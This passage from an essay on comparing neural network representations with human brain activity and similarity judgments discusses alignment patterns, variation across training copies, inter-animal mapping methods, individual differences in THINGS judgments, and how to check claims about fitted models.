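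Höfling and colleagues added a second test. They compared each network layer with all the brain regions, not just the one it was supposed to model, and called the resulting list of scores an alignment pattern. They got a brain region's own pattern by comparing it with all the regions in other people's brains. A network passes if its pattern correlates with the region's about as well as the best network's does.

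Here is a made-up example with three regions, where both networks match the early visual area V1 equally well:

| | V1 | V4 | MT | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 in another brain | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Network A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Network B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.33 |

Network B resembles the motion area MT more than it resembles V1, so it's a poor model of V1 despite its equal score.

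In the real data, the patterns were very consistent from person to person, but no network matched them as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 video networks, which had the highest ordinary scores overall, failed the second test for most regions. Höfling and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores may be enough to choose a tool for predicting brain activity, but that claims about shared computation need stronger evidence, including causal tests.

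I think this conclusion carries over to similarity judgments. It doesn't depend on flexible fitting, because the main analysis correlates RDMs without fitting anything. But alignment patterns are still correlations and miss some differences. A network that scored 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 in the example would have a correlation of 0.98 with the brain's pattern, although its scores for the three regions differ little.

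### Differences between copies of the same network

If a network's own representation is its unmodified geometry, much of what makes it different from other networks is due to chance in training. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a small convolutional network to sort photographs into ten categories. The copies had the same architecture and saw the same images in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies were similar, ranging from 84.4% to 85.9%.

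Mehrer and colleagues compared the copies' RDMs for 1,000 test images and squared the correlations to get the proportion of variance two copies share. It fell with each layer, to 44% in the last, which is about the same as for networks trained on completely separate photographs of the same categories.

The size of the effect depends on the distance measure, the network and the layer. With Euclidean distances instead of correlation distances, the copies shared 74% of the variance in the last layer. For AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, the lowest value was 62%, and the layer just before the class scores reached 84%. The 84% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92, much higher than the 0.2 to 0.5 between the different unmodified networks in Avitan and Golan's set. The two studies used different images and measures, but random starting weights probably explain only a small part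 of the differences between those networks.

The relations between categories were mostly the same across copies. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the embeddings in each category and compared only the ten averages, the shared variance in the last layer rose from 44% to 88%. The copies differed mainly in how they arranged photographs within a category. Training to classify images barely constrains this arrangement, since a photograph of a dog only has to be grouped with other photographs of dogs.

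Mehrer and colleagues expect that reweighting the features would probably not make copies of one design more consistent, because their category averages already agree. If they are right, a linear fit could remove differences between designs but leave many differences between copies. A comparison with a single photograph per object type, like the one on THINGS, would miss most of the differences between copies.

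Training also made the copies less alike. Their shared variance was high after the first pass through the training images and fell as their accuracy rose. This shows that better performance doesn't always bring representations closer together. It doesn't refute the idea that more capable networks converge, because it compares stages of training in one small architecture.

Avitan and Golan used one trained copy of each network, so a network's shift after the fit reflects both its design and the peculiarities of that copy. Attributing a shift to an architecture or a training goal would require repeating the fit with several separately trained copies of each network.

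### How much transformation is legitimate

Differences between copies are also the best argument *for* flexible fits. Two human brains don't match neuron for neuron, so a comparison that requires such a match would rule out one human brain as a model of another. That is too strict to be useful for judging networks.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, turn this argument into a method. They look for the strictest set of mappings that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They then allow only those mappings when comparing a network with a brain. This tests whether the network matches an animal's brain as well as another animal of the same species does.

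They tried this on copies of one network with different random starts, on recordings from 31 mice and on fMRI data from people. In all three, pairing up individual units was the worst method for predicting one network, mouse or person from another. For the human data, a regularized linear regression worked best.

The network copies showed why even a linear map can be inadequate. In the middle layers, the inputs to the activation function (a nonlinear step that each unit applies) were almost linearly related between copies, but the outputs were less so. Thobani and colleagues got much better predictions by undoing the activation function, applying a linear map and then reapplying the activation function. They found signs of the same effect in the mice.

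A mapping that is too strict can also make it harder to tell different things apart. To measure this, Thobani and colleagues use the score

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between the same brain area in different animals and b is the average dissimilarity between different areas. Suppose a suitable mapping gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, so that s is 0.67. A stricter mapping might raise the dissimilarities to 0.7 and 0.8. Everything now looks different from everything else, and s drops to 0.13. A very flexible mapping causes the opposite problem, because it makes different areas look alike.

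Thobani and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting well and identifying the right mechanism, whereas Avitan and Golan found a sharp one. I think both can be right, because Avitan and Golan's candidates always included the exact network that had generated the choices. There were no individual differences between that candidate and the target, so a strict comparison was not at a disadvantage. If the correct candidate had been a separately trained copy instead, comparing unmodified embeddings might have done much worse. On the other hand, Thobani and colleagues mainly tested whether their mappings separate brain areas or network layers, which is a different task from telling twenty networks apart by their odd-one-out choices.

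Their method also maps in both directions, which Avitan and Golan's fit doesn't. Suppose people rely on ten properties, and a network encodes those ten plus 90 unrelated ones, all with equal variance. A linear map from the network to people could be perfect, but the best map from people to the network would explain only 10% of the network's variance. The usual fit doesn't reveal the extra properties because it gives them little weight. In the human fMRI data, mapping from brains to networks strongly separated the candidate networks, while mapping from networks to brains hardly did.

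There are still good reasons to judge unmodified features. Avitan and Golan point out that an unfitted network is unlikely to predict human judgments well by chance. The original distances also matter in practice, because image search software often uses them directly. And a network that has to be changed a lot before it matches human judgments doesn't explain why people arrange objects as they do, since that arrangement came from the human data.

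But the original distances aren't a definitive measure of the model's representation either. They describe how the features vary, not necessarily how the network uses them, because the next layer can give a lot of weight to a feature that contributes little to the distances.

Under the inter-animal approach, a sensible compromise would be to allow a network as much transformation as one person needs to match another. After the fit, the geometry of a typical network in Avitan and Golan's set correlates with its original geometry at only about 0.53. Nobody appears to have measured whether people's similarity judgments on the THINGS images differ from one another by nearly that much.

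### Whose geometry the networks converge on

The participants who made the THINGS similarity judgments averaged only about 380 choices each. That is far too few to estimate how any one person sees the similarities among all the objects, so researchers have to pool the data across people. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* lists 6,619 women and 4,400 men among the participants, with an average age of about 37 for those who reported it.

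Pooling judgments from different people can produce a similarity geometry that matches no individual's. Suppose people are asked to pick the odd one out from a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine. Half always pick the fire engine, because the other two are fruit, and half always pick the banana, because the other two are red. The pooled data then give each of these choices a probability of 50%, as if everyone were undecided between them. A network fitted to the data learns to assign them equal probability, even though each person always makes the same choice.

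Real disagreements are less extreme, but many seem stable, so Hebart and colleagues recommend that future work study individual differences instead of just collecting more judgments.

Even one person's geometry may change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts an old dispute in psychology about this. In 1977 Amos Tversky rejected the idea that similarity is a distance, because people's judgments depend on context and can be asymmetric. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can predict judgments very well if the weight of each dimension changes with context. If that is how people judge similarity, they reweight dimensions all the time, and the THINGS geometry averages over contexts as well as people.

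Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied individual differences more directly in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*. Eight people had each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. The researchers started with DreamSim, a model of how people in general judge similarity, and learned one weight per feature for each person, which is the same kind of adjustment as a diagonal W.

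The weights, learned from 80 photographs and tested on the other 20, raised the average rank correlation with each person's own judgments from 0.25 to 0.31, with gains for all eight people. Part of the gain could come from adapting DreamSim to the arrangement task, which would help everyone equally. But the personalized models also reproduced who judged similarly to whom, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 28 pairs of people. So some of the differences between people behave like different weights on common features.

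Next, Chong and colleagues fine-tuned models that predict each person's brain activity from an image. They used either the general version of DreamSim or the personalized one as the target:

| Model of a person's brain activity | Agreement with that person's judgments | Match with the pattern of similarities between people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Fine-tuned on general similarity | 0.29 | −0.10 |
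| Fine-tuned on personalized similarity | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Fine-tuning on general similarity made the models agree better with each person, but it didn't capture which people were alike. This is unsurprising because the general target contains no information about individuals, but it shows that a model can become more "human-aligned" without better modeling how any two people differ. These are brain models of only eight people, so ordinary vision networks fitted to THINGS may not behave the same way.

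Whether individual differences in judgment also appear in brain activity seems to depend on the brain region. Using measured activity from 19 visual regions, Chong and colleagues found no significant relationship between how similar people's judgments were and how similar their brain activity was. But *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* reports that activity in two temporal lobe regions predicts a person's own fine-grained judgments better than it predicts someone else's.

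The common geometry that fitted networks move toward is best described as the average similarity judgments of a large group of online workers in one task. That average predicts new choices well and may be very useful, but fitting the same network to different people would probably give several different human geometries.

### What one can say about a fitted model

Interpretability researchers study what a network's features represent and how the network uses them. A fitted model that predicts people's choices about new objects gives them good evidence about which information the original features contain. But the fitted geometry doesn't show how prominent this information was in the original network, or whether the network uses it.

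It is easy to check how prominent a direction in the fitted space was before the fit. An image's score along a fitted direction v is xWv, so Wv is the matching direction in the original space, and we can measure how much of the original variance lies along it. That share may be very small. For example, if a direction accounts for 0.1% of the original variance, and W stretches it tenfold and leaves everything else unchanged, its variance grows a hundredfold and it then accounts for about 9% of the total.

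Testing whether the network uses the information requires intervening in the original network, for example by removing that direction from its embeddings and checking whether the class scores change.

Anyone labeling a feature should look at the highest-scoring images and also look for images that ought to score high but don't. Mahner and colleagues tested their labels for the network's dimensions with heat maps of important image regions, computer-generated images and deliberately altered photographs, and the results largely supported the labels. Only the direct comparison with people showed that the "animal" dimension missed some animals and included cages.

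Different claims therefore need different checks:

| Claim | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| The network encodes whether something is an animal | The fitted model, on new objects |
| The network places animals close together | Distances between the original embeddings |
| The network uses this information to classify images | The original network, with the information removed |
| Networks of this design organize images this way | Several original copies with different random starts |
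| Two networks recognize animals in the same way | Both original networks, on images where cues such as fur and faces conflict |

Fine-tuning changes the network itself, so there is no separate W to leave out, and some of the resulting features may be new. To test this, one can fit a linear map from the features of a saved copy of the original network to those of the fine-tuned network, then check its predictions on new images. If the map predicts the fine-tuned network's features well, fine-tuning mostly reweighted existing features. If it fails for some feature, a linear readout could not have extracted that feature from the original layer, and claims about it apply only to the fine-tuned network.
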